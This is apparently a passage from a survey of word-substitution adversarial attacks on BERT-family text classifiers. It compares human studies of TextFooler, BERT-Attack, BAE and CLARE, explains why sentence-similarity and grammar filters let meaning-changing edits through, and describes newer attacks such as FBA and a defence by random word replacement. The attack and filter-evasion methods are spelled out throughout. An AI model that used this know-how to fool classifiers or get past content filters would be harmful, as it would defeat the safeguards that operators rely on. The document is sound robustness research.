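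The texts were reviews of at most 50 words from IMDB, Yelp and Rotten Tomatoes. Nine attacks from the TextAttack library had altered them to fool DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT. Besides the three that use a masked language model, the attacks included TextFooler, PWWS, another greedy attack and three that use evolutionary algorithms.

Each participant first read five altered and five unaltered texts, one at a time and without seeing the other version of each. For each text, they chose a sentiment, said whether it was grammatical, rated how clear it was and decided whether a person had written it or a computer had altered it. They then read four more altered texts and tried to identify the changed words, knowing how many there were. Finally, they compared those four texts with the originals and judged whether the attack had added grammatical errors and whether the meaning was the same.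 Each of the nine altered texts came from a different attack.

The table gives results for the three contextual attacks, TextFooler, and all nine attacks together. Readers rated clarity and meaning from 1 to 4. For meaning, 1 is "no" (the text doesn't preserve it) and 4 is "yes".

| Texts | Correct sentiment (%) | Suspected of alteration (%) | Errors added (%) | Clarity | Meaning kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
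| Originals | 88.8 | 21.4 | – | 3.44 | – |
| TextFooler | 85.9 | 61.5 | 50.5 | 2.72 | 2.47 |
| BERT-Attack | 71.1 | 63.9 | 55.4 | 2.40 | 2.07 |
| BAE | 55.4 | 50.6 | 29.0 | 2.64 | 1.70 |
| CLARE | 55.4 | 55.9 | 16.4 | 2.88 | 1.70 |
| All nine attacks | 71.9 | 60.3 | 40.6 | 2.60 | 2.11 |

For five of the nine attacks, including all three that use a masked language model (the contextual attacks), readers chose the correct label significantly less often than they did for the original texts. For TextFooler, the difference was not significant. With about 200 judgements per contextual attack, the margin of error is six or seven points, so the gap between TextFooler and the contextual attacks is not due to chance.

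Readers judged the sentiment of BAE's and CLARE's texts only slightly more accurately than guessing, which would score 50%. If every altered review still had a clear sentiment, and readers made mistakes as often as on the originals, a score of 55.4% would mean that the attack had reversed the sentiment of about 43% of the reviews. If the attack had instead made some reviews so unclear that readers could only guess, the same score would mean that about 86% of them were unclear. Reversal is the more likely explanation, at least for CLARE, because readers rated its texts slightly clearer than TextFooler's, whose sentiment they usually judged correctly.

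Readers found BAE and CLARE, which mask the original word, less suspicious than BERT-Attack and far less likely to add grammatical errors. BERT-Attack, which leaves the word visible, did better on sentiment and meaning. Zhou and colleagues' "strong wine" example had suggested the same trade-off. The attacks also differ in other ways, so the survey can't prove that masking is the cause.

Readers also had more trouble finding the contextual replacements. When they knew how many words an attack had changed, they identified 54.7% of TextFooler's, 45.3% of BAE's, 44.3% of BERT-Attack's and 39.4% of CLARE's. These rates overstate readers' ability to spot changes, because picking words at random from a text with 30% of its words changed would find 30% of them on average. CLARE's rate is also harder to interpret than the others, because merging two words can leave no new word for readers to identify.

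As the number of changed words rose, readers became more suspicious, found the texts less clear and thought they kept less of the meaning. This last result supports Hauser and colleagues' assumption that several changes are harder to accept than one. But Dyrmishi and colleagues found no correlation between the number of changed words and whether readers chose the correct sentiment. One plausible reason is that a single word can reverse a short review, as when "bad" replaces "good", and further changes then make little difference to the label.

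This affects how the averages should be read, because Dyrmishi and colleagues deliberately sampled texts with different degrees of change, up to 40% of the words, to study the effect. About three quarters of the judgements on isolated BERT-Attack texts were of texts with more than a fifth of their words changed. In its designers' own experiments, the attack changed 1% to 15% of the words on average. The survey therefore probably overstates how suspicious and unclear BERT-Attack's typical output is. It also favours two of the evolutionary attacks, which never change more than 20% of a text. The sentiment figures should be less affected, since they didn't vary with the number of changes.

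One set of results in Dyrmishi and colleagues' paper looks reversed. When readers saw only the altered text, they reportedly found grammatical errors most often in CLARE's texts (53.8%) and least often in BERT-Attack's (23.7%). But when readers saw the original beside the altered text, they said that BERT-Attack had added errors most often and CLARE least often. The questionnaire asked whether the text respects grammar rules, so "yes" meant no errors. If the reported percentages count the "yes" answers, the two sets of results agree. This would also explain two findings that the paper treats as surprising, that readers were more suspicious of texts without errors and that they saw fewer errors in texts with more changes.

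### BERT-Attack in the AdvGLUE benchmark

Human readers also helped to build *Adversarial GLUE*, a benchmark of adversarial texts. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021) applied 14 attack methods, including BERT-Attack but not BAE or CLARE, to five standard language tasks, then discarded the examples they considered unreliable.

To pass the automatic filters, an example had to fool three victim models, one based on BERT and two on RoBERTa, and a word-level attack could change no more than 15% of the words. Five crowd workers, who had qualified by correctly labelling at least 85% of a set of practice examples, then labelled each remaining example. An example was kept if at least four of the five agreed and the majority chose the original label.

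The table gives attack success rates before and after all the filtering, averaged over the three victim models. In QQP, the classifier decides whether two questions are duplicates.

| Task | BERT-Attack: before (%) | BERT-Attack: after (%) | TextFooler: before (%) | TextFooler: after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 39.8 | 4.0 | 95.4 | 9.0 |
| MNLI | 65.0 | 2.6 | 61.5 | 1.6 |
| RTE | 72.1 | 5.6 | 75.7 | 8.1 |
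| QNLI | 60.5 | 2.7 | 67.0 | 2.9 |
| QQP | 43.7 | 0.8 | 48.6 | 1.7 |

The filters removed 90% to 98% of BERT-Attack's successes and 89% to 98% of TextFooler's. In Wang, Xu and colleagues' breakdown over all the attacks, automatic filters removed 60% to 80% of the examples before any worker judged them, because the examples failed to fool the other models or changed too many words. Workers disagreed with one another on 30% to 40% of the rest and agreed on a different label for 20% to 30%, so roughly half of the examples that people read failed, and sometimes more. This breakdown doesn't support the abstract's claim that around 90% of adversarial examples either change the meaning or mislead human annotators.

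Even that figure isn't representative of ordinary output, because the examples were filtered. The limit on changed words should have made the remaining examples better than average. Requiring them to fool three models may have made them worse, because an example can easily fool all three if the word changes have altered its correct label.

Before the final selection, the workers' agreement on labels, measured by Fleiss' kappa, ranged from 0.14 to 0.32 for BERT-Attack and from 0.05 to 0.32 for TextFooler. A kappa of 0 is the agreement expected by chance, and 1 is perfect agreement. Values this low mean that readers could not agree on a label for many of the altered texts. Agreement was higher for BERT-Attack on three tasks and lower on two, so candidates from BERT gave no consistent advantage over synonyms from a table in this experiment.

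### Why the studies disagree

The studies' results differ most for BAE. Readers gave the correct sentiment to 84% to 85% of its texts in its designers' study and to 55% in the survey by Dyrmishi and colleagues. This difference of about 30 points is too large to be explained by the small samples. The two studies ran different programs, and the TextAttack version used in the survey lacks BAE's antonym filter. The missing filter is a likely cause, although neither study ran both versions on the same texts with the same readers.

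The two comparisons of CLARE with TextFooler gave opposite results on meaning. Workers who read news stories preferred CLARE's versions by 56% to 16%, but readers of reviews rated CLARE 1.70 and TextFooler 2.47. The news workers were told to ignore names and numbers, and they compared a story lightly edited by CLARE with one heavily edited by TextFooler. The review survey reduced this difference in editing by sampling each attack at many levels of change. CLARE's texts were still more lightly edited, but readers judged that they kept less of the meaning. CLARE may therefore have done better with the news workers because it changed fewer words, not because it chose better ones.

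The survey also used the library's version of CLARE, which is more permissive than the original, and an attack without an antonym list has more chances to reverse a meaning in reviews than in news stories.

For BERT-Attack, the layout of the task probably matters most. In the original evaluation, annotators read whole film reviews in which about nine words in 215 had been changed, with no marks to show where. Hauser and colleagues instead highlighted the single changed word in a short fragment. They argue that people comparing two long documents won't bother with the details, and so tend to call them similar. A reader who misses "inordinately recommend" in a long review will notice it when it is highlighted. Reading a whole text shows whether an ordinary reader would reach the same verdict, while highlighting a word shows whether the substitution itself was sound.

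An attack can change a review's details while leaving its sentiment the same, which explains some apparent conflicts between results. Hauser and colleagues estimate that under 2% of BERT-Attack's successes are valid, meaning that they preserve the original text's meaning, while readers in the survey gave 71% of its texts the correct sentiment. The 71% is more relevant to whether a classifier made a mistake. The stricter test matters when the attack is supposed to produce paraphrases.

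The two studies that rated meaning for several attacks, by Hauser and colleagues and by Dyrmishi and colleagues, asked different questions but ranked three of the attacks in the same order. TextFooler kept meaning best, followed by BERT-Attack and then BAE. This agreement is the strongest human evidence that candidates from a masked language model keep meaning less well than counter-fitted synonyms. However, both studies generated their texts with TextAttack, so any fault in the library's versions of the attacks would have affected both. Rating the output of the designers' own programs, with their antonym filters switched on, would show how much of the difference comes from the candidates and how much from the missing filters.

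## Filters for meaning and what they cost the attack

A masked language model proposes words that fit a sentence, and the attacks rely on filters to reject those that change its meaning. Each filter measures meaning indirectly, for example by computing the cosine between two sentence vectors or checking whether a word is on a list of antonyms. A filter inflates the success rate when it accepts words that change the meaning and lowers it when it rejects good substitutes.

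### Sentence similarity

A simplified model shows why one bad word barely affects sentence similarity. Suppose a text's vector is the sum of one vector per word, and the word vectors all have the same length and stand at right angles to one another. If an attack replaces m of the n words with unrelated ones, then

cosine = (n − m) / n

In the 15-word window that TextFooler, BAE and CLARE use, replacing one word with an unrelated word gives a cosine of 0.933. Over a full AG News story of 46 words, the same change gives 0.978. BAE's published minimum cosine is 0.8 and CLARE's is 0.7, so both would accept the change. An antonym would score higher, because opposites tend to have similar vectors. If "good" and "bad" had a cosine of 0.7, swapping them in the window would give (14 + 0.7) / 15, or 0.98.

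The Universal Sentence Encoder is more complicated than a sum of word vectors, but Chiang and Lee found that it behaves in much the same way. They took the AG News stories that TextFooler had altered and put random words of a single kind, such as antonyms or synonyms in the right sense, at one to ten of the changed positions. They then measured the similarity to the original over a 15-word window.

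Similarity fell as the number of replaced words grew, but it stayed above about 0.80 even when the replacements were random common words. Antonyms scored almost the same as synonyms, and synonyms for the wrong sense of a word scored the same as synonyms for the right sense. Other forms of the original word, such as a verb in a different tense, scored highest. These are averages, and scores for individual texts overlapped so much that no threshold could have separated valid changes from invalid ones. Comparing whole texts instead of windows raised all the scores.

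Other encoders gave mixed results. Two models trained on STS-B, a set of sentence pairs with human similarity ratings, separated antonyms from synonyms better on average, but the one based on DistilBERT still poorly separated synonyms that fit the word's sense in context from those that didn't. Yoo and Qi used this DistilBERT encoder in A2T-MLM with a minimum similarity of 0.9, and training on that attack's output still made classifiers less accurate. Two stronger general-purpose encoders, one of them trained on a billion pairs of texts, did no better than the Universal Sentence Encoder. Chiang and Lee note that most encoders never learn to distinguish sentences that share nearly all their words.

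They suggest trying encoders such as DiffCSE, which is trained to be sensitive to small differences, and testing any filter on the odd sentences that attacks produce before relying on it. The advice about testing also applies to large language models, which Guo and colleagues used in 2026 to assess altered texts.

Hauser and colleagues give some evidence in favour of similarity scores. Among the 400 changes that their workers rated in context, those with higher sentence similarity were more likely to pass as preserving the meaning. The two findings are compatible because the 400 changes came from four attacks with very different filters, and so included many words that had little to do with the original. Sentence similarity can help to identify such words and still fail to separate "good" from "bad".

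### Why BAE's insertions score well

BAE-R+I (replace and insert) had a higher average sentence similarity than BAE-R (replace only) in all 21 combinations of dataset and victim model that Garg and Ramakrishnan tested. Against BERT, the difference ranged from 0.001 on TREC to 0.058 on Amazon reviews. But readers' accuracy in identifying sentiment was 1.4 to 5.0 percentage points lower for BAE-R+I texts than for BAE-R texts, depending on the dataset.

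The simplified model suggests a reason. Inserting an unrelated word into a text of n words gives a cosine of √(n / (n + 1)), because all the original words are still there. For a 15-word text, the model gives these scores:

| Change | Cosine |
|---|---|
| Insert one word | 0.968 |
| Replace one word | 0.933 |
| Replace one word and insert one | 0.904 |
| Replace two words | 0.867 |

An inserted word lowers the similarity score about half as much as a replacement, regardless of how it affects the meaning. BAE-R+I can therefore score higher than BAE-R if its insertions let it fool the classifier with fewer replacements. Readers preferred BAE-R despite its lower scores, and Garg and Ramakrishnan take this as a sign that the encoder measures meaning poorly. But the preference is small for a study of this size, so it is safer to conclude that the higher similarity scores brought no visible benefit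 to readers.

The same bias could inflate CLARE's similarity scores. On AG News, CLARE averaged 0.76 and BERT-Attack 0.71. When Li, Zhang and colleagues allowed only the Replace action, CLARE's score fell to 0.72, so most of its lead came from inserting and merging words. On Yelp reviews, CLARE scored 0.78 and TextFooler 0.70, but readers in Dyrmishi and colleagues' survey thought TextFooler kept the meaning of reviews better.

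### Word similarity and antonym lists

A filter can also compare the original word directly with its substitute, using the cosine similarity of their counter-fitted embeddings. Chiang and Lee tested how well this score separates right-sense synonyms, which they count as valid, from other kinds of words. Changing the threshold changes the filter's precision (the share of accepted words that are valid) and recall (the share of valid words that it accepts). A perfect filter has an area of 1 under the precision-recall curve.

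| Right-sense synonyms compared with | Area under the curve |
|---|---|
| Antonyms | 0.980 |
| Random rare words | 0.919 |
| Random common words | 0.900 |
| Synonyms in the wrong sense | 0.627 |
| Other forms of the same word | 0.433 |

Word similarity is good at removing antonyms and unrelated words, which sentence similarity tends to miss. It does much worse with wrong-sense synonyms because it ignores the sentence. Chiang and Lee treat 0.5 as the result of guessing, so they conclude from a score of 0.433 that other forms of a word get higher similarity scores than its true synonyms. But guessing would give 0.5 only if word forms and synonyms were equally common in the test. If word forms outnumbered synonyms, 0.433 could be better than guessing.

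The antonym score may also be somewhat inflated, because counter-fitting and Chiang and Lee's test both take their antonyms from dictionaries. It still suggests that BAE's original antonym filter, which uses counter-fitted embeddings, would catch most ordinary opposites.

An antonym list is narrower, because it rejects only the listed pairs. It would stop "bad" from replacing "good", but not "enhance" from replacing "impact" in CLARE's restaurant review. Neither this list nor word similarity can check an inserted word. Word similarity also gives no score for a word missing from the table, so the attack's designer has to decide whether to accept or reject such words.

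### Parts of speech and grammar checkers

A part-of-speech filter can reject a verb that replaces an adjective, but not an antonym with the same part of speech as the original word. According to Chiang and Lee, TextFooler uses a looser filter that lets nouns and verbs replace each other, and one of its outputs changes "Unions representing workers" to "Syndicates portrayal worker".

Grammar checkers miss many errors like these. Chiang and Lee took 1,039 AG News stories in which LanguageTool found no errors and put verbs into wrong forms, using rules designed to make every sentence ungrammatical. For example, they changed "IBM to hire even more new workers" to "IBM to hires even more new workers". On average, they altered 4.37 verbs per story and LanguageTool reported 0.97 errors, so it caught at most about 22% of the wrong verbs. It caught none in the three stories printed in the paper. Comparisons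 that count errors with LanguageTool probably understate how ungrammatical the altered texts are.

Combining strict filters can leave the attack relying on flawed substitutions that all of them miss. Morris and colleagues had tightened TextFooler by requiring a word similarity of at least 0.90, a sentence similarity of at least 0.98 and no new errors detected by LanguageTool. Chiang and Lee found that the tightened attack often just changed the form of a word. In one news story, it changed "Chavez Recall Vote" in the headline to "Chavez Recall Voted" and "world oil market" in the text to "world oil marketed". Different forms of a word have very similar vectors, so they pass both similarity limits, and LanguageTool often fails to detect the error.

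Such an attack keeps most of the meaning, and the classifier's mistake may be real. But the attack tests how the classifier handles bad grammar, which is not the weakness that synonym attacks are supposed to measure.

### The cost of stricter limits

When Li, Zhang and colleagues removed CLARE's similarity check, the attack's success rate on AG News rose by only 3.3 percentage points. Removing the masked language model's probability threshold instead raised it by 16.6 points. The similarity check has little effect either because it rejects few of the edits that CLARE would choose or because CLARE easily finds others.

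A similarity limit can also be weak because the program compares each new version of a text with the previous version instead of the original. Hauser and colleagues noticed this in the TextFooler program they ran. TextFooler's minimum cosine of 0.878 allows an angle of up to 28.6° between the vectors of the two versions. After two changes the text could be 57° away from the original, a cosine of 0.54, and after three, 86° away, a cosine of 0.07.

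They reran the attack with different limits. In each row of the table, every replacement also had to reach the minimum word similarity.

| Minimum word similarity | Minimum sentence similarity | Compared with | AG News: success (%) | Yelp: success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | None | – | 88.8 | 91.4 |
| 0.5 | 0.878 | Previous version | 85.0 | 90.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.878 | Original | 25.0 | 49.2 |
| 0.7 | 0.85 | Original | 22.5 | 42.6 |
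| 0.7 | 0.90 | Original | 11.6 | 25.2 |
| 0.8 | 0.90 | Original | 7.5 | 11.1 |

In TextFooler's default setup, the sentence filter prevented hardly any attacks. When the filter instead compared each altered text with the original, at the same threshold, the attack's success rate on AG News fell by 60 percentage points.

The encoder barely reacts to bad words, so the filter may have this large effect mainly because it limits how many words the attack can change. Similarity falls with every changed word, even when each replacement is good. In the simplified model, a minimum of 0.878 allows only one unrelated word in a window of 15. Such a limit would hinder TextFooler, which usually changes nearly a quarter of the words in an AG News story.

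Hauser and colleagues also added a minimum word similarity of 0.5 to BERT-Attack, BAE and PWWS, which had none.

| Attack | AG News: no word limit (%) | AG News: with limit (%) | Yelp: no word limit (%) | Yelp: with limit (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Attack | 79.4 | 20.7 | 93.5 | 49.5 |
| BAE | 14.3 | 0.3 | 31.5 | 0.4 |
| PWWS | 65.0 | 16.4 | 92.2 | 33.3 |

Filtering for meaning removed about three quarters of BERT-Attack's successes on AG News and nearly half on Yelp. It left BAE with about three successful attacks on AG News stories and about four on Yelp reviews.

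### A robust classifier or too few candidates

Hauser and colleagues conclude from their experiments that BERT is much more robust than research on attacks suggests, but the results with the word limit don't establish this by themselves. TextFooler has the same limit of 0.5 and fooled the same classifier on 85.0% of the AG News stories, so the classifier clearly doesn't withstand every replacement the limit allows. BERT-Attack's fall to 20.7% must then be due largely to how few of its candidates pass the limit.

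Chiang and Lee's counts make this plausible, since on average only one or two of 30 BERT predictions were synonyms or other forms of the original word. After the word limit was applied, BAE may have had nothing to try at many positions. Hauser and colleagues similarly attribute BAE's near-zero success to how few words are predicted by BERT, close to the original in the counter-fitted space and also acceptable to the sentence filter.

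The limit probably removes some good candidates too. PWWS takes all its candidates from WordNet's synonyms, yet it lost 75% of its successes on AG News. Most of those synonyms have the wrong sense and should be removed, but a filter that ignores the sentence can't tell them from the good ones. Hauser and colleagues object to Morris and colleagues' limits of 0.90 and 0.98 because their own workers had accepted some changes with lower scores.

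On the other hand, a limit of 0.5 is still too lenient by their workers' standard. TextFooler meets it, and only 24% of its changes passed when workers saw them in context. Among the words that pass the filter, the attacks also tend to pick those with low similarity, presumably because they affect the classifier more, so the words they use are worse than average. The 20.7% therefore doesn't estimate how often the classifier makes a genuine mistake. To estimate that, readers would have to judge both the changes that remain and a sample of the candidates that the filter removed.

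Hauser and colleagues also argue that the remaining attacks are easy to defend against. They trained the classifier on texts with randomly replaced words, then added a step during classification. This step makes eight copies of a text, replaces 40% of the words in each with random neighbours from the counter-fitted space, and adds up the classifier's logits for the eight copies. With the word limit in place, the training cut BERT-Attack's success rate on Yelp from 49.5% to 16.5%, and the extra step cut it to 4.9%. On AG News, the rate fell from 20.7% to 18.6% and then to 3.7%.

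Many of the successful attacks thus depend on a particular choice of words and fail when the surrounding words change. But BERT-Attack searched for these attacks without the extra step in place. An attacker who could query the whole system might find changes that still work after that step, and Hauser and colleagues leave that test to future work.

### Later attacks that combine context and meaning

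Some later attacks change how they generate or select candidates instead of just adding stricter filters. Ni, Sun and Liu (2023), in *Fraud's Bargain Attack*, draw replacements from a masked language model and from a table of embeddings at the same time. Their attack, FBA, can also insert and remove words. To replace a word, it masks the position and gives each possible replacement v the probability

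p(v) = a₁ × p_MLM(v) + a₂ × T(v) / k + a₃ × N(v) / k

Here p_MLM(v) is the masked language model's probability for v. T(v) is 1 if v is among the model's top k predictions and 0 otherwise, and N(v) is 1 if v is among the original word's k nearest neighbours. The three weights add up to 1.

In the earlier invented example, "The waiter was friendly", the model gave "rude" a probability of 0.05 and "polite" 0.03. Suppose k is 10, the weights are 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4, both words are among the top predictions, and only "polite" is a neighbour of "friendly". Then "rude" gets 0.045 and "polite" gets 0.079, so the table reverses their order. But "rude" remains a candidate, because FBA accepts words from either source. The neighbours may also include opposites, because they come from BERT's own embeddings rather than counter-fitted ones.

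FBA doesn't use a greedy search. It proposes random changes and accepts or rejects each one by the Metropolis-Hastings algorithm, a standard method for sampling from a complicated distribution. The algorithm favours texts with a high value of

R + λ × sentence similarity

R is one minus the probability of the correct class, but it stops rising once that probability falls to 1/K, where K is the number of classes. Beyond that point, only similarity to the original can improve the score. FBA sometimes accepts a lower-scoring text, which lets it undo an earlier change. It returns the successful text with the fewest changes.

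Ni and colleagues compared FBA with other attacks on AG News, using a classifier based on a distilled RoBERTa model. "Proposals only" is FBA without the step that accepts or rejects changes.

| Attack | Success (%) | Sentence similarity | Words changed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BAE | 19.5 | 0.72 | 11.3 |
| BERT-Attack | 47.7 | 0.73 | 17.4 |
| CLARE | 71.3 | 0.66 | 14.2 |
| Proposals only | 21.4 | 0.71 | 17.2 |
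| FBA | 81.9 | 0.80 | 11.0 |

Mixing the two sources of candidates can't alone explain FBA's lead, since the same mixture without the selection step succeeded on only 21.4% of the stories. FBA's high similarity scores are partly a result of its design, because it selects texts using the same kind of score that the comparison reports. If the encoder rates an antonym as highly as a synonym, that score won't favor the synonym.

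*Towards Semantics- and Domain-Aware Adversarial Attacks* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2023) retrains the masked language model itself to prevent two faults, both illustrated with film reviews. The first is reversing the meaning, as when BERT-Attack changed "the top japanese animations" to "the bottom japanese animations". The second is using a word that doesn't belong in a film review, as when BAE changed "the performances are immaculate" to "the finances are immaculate".

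To make the model more sensitive to meaning, they create two altered copies of each training sentence. In about 20% of its nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs, one copy has synonyms, broader terms or other forms of the same words, and the other has antonyms. All the replacements come from WordNet. Training then pulls the first copy's vector towards the original's and pushes the second away, by minimising

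L = −log [ exp(s⁺/τ) / Σ (exp(sⱼ⁺/τ) + exp(sⱼ⁻/τ)) ]

Here s⁺ is the cosine between the original and its similar copy, and the sum runs over the similar and opposite copies of every sentence in the training batch. The temperature τ is 0.05, which is small enough that even slight differences in cosine change the loss noticeably. For a batch of one sentence, if the cosine is 0.95 for the similar copy and 0.90 for the opposite copy, the loss is 0.31. If the opposite copy's cosine falls to 0.50, the loss is almost zero.

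To address the second fault, they continue ordinary masked training on texts like those the victim model classifies. For example, to attack a classifier of MR film reviews, they train on IMDB or SST-2. They avoid the victim model's own training set because candidates that resemble it too closely fool the classifier less often. They alternate between the two kinds of training because they expect that doing both at once would make the model propose only close paraphrases, which rarely change a prediction.

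The resulting attack masks each important word and filters the predictions by sentence similarity and part of speech. On MR, it fooled a BERT classifier on 65.4% of the reviews, compared with 63.4% for TextFooler, 56.4% for BAE and 55.4% for BERT-Attack.

It isn't clear how training on antonyms would help during an attack. Zhang and colleagues mask the original word, so even the retrained model can't determine which of two opposites was there.

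The paper's own examples are not very convincing either. Where BERT-Attack used "bottom", the new attack produced "rivals the high japanese animations", which is hardly natural English. In place of "the finances are immaculate", it produced "the script are immaculate". This stays on the subject of film but praises the writing instead of the acting and adds a grammatical error.
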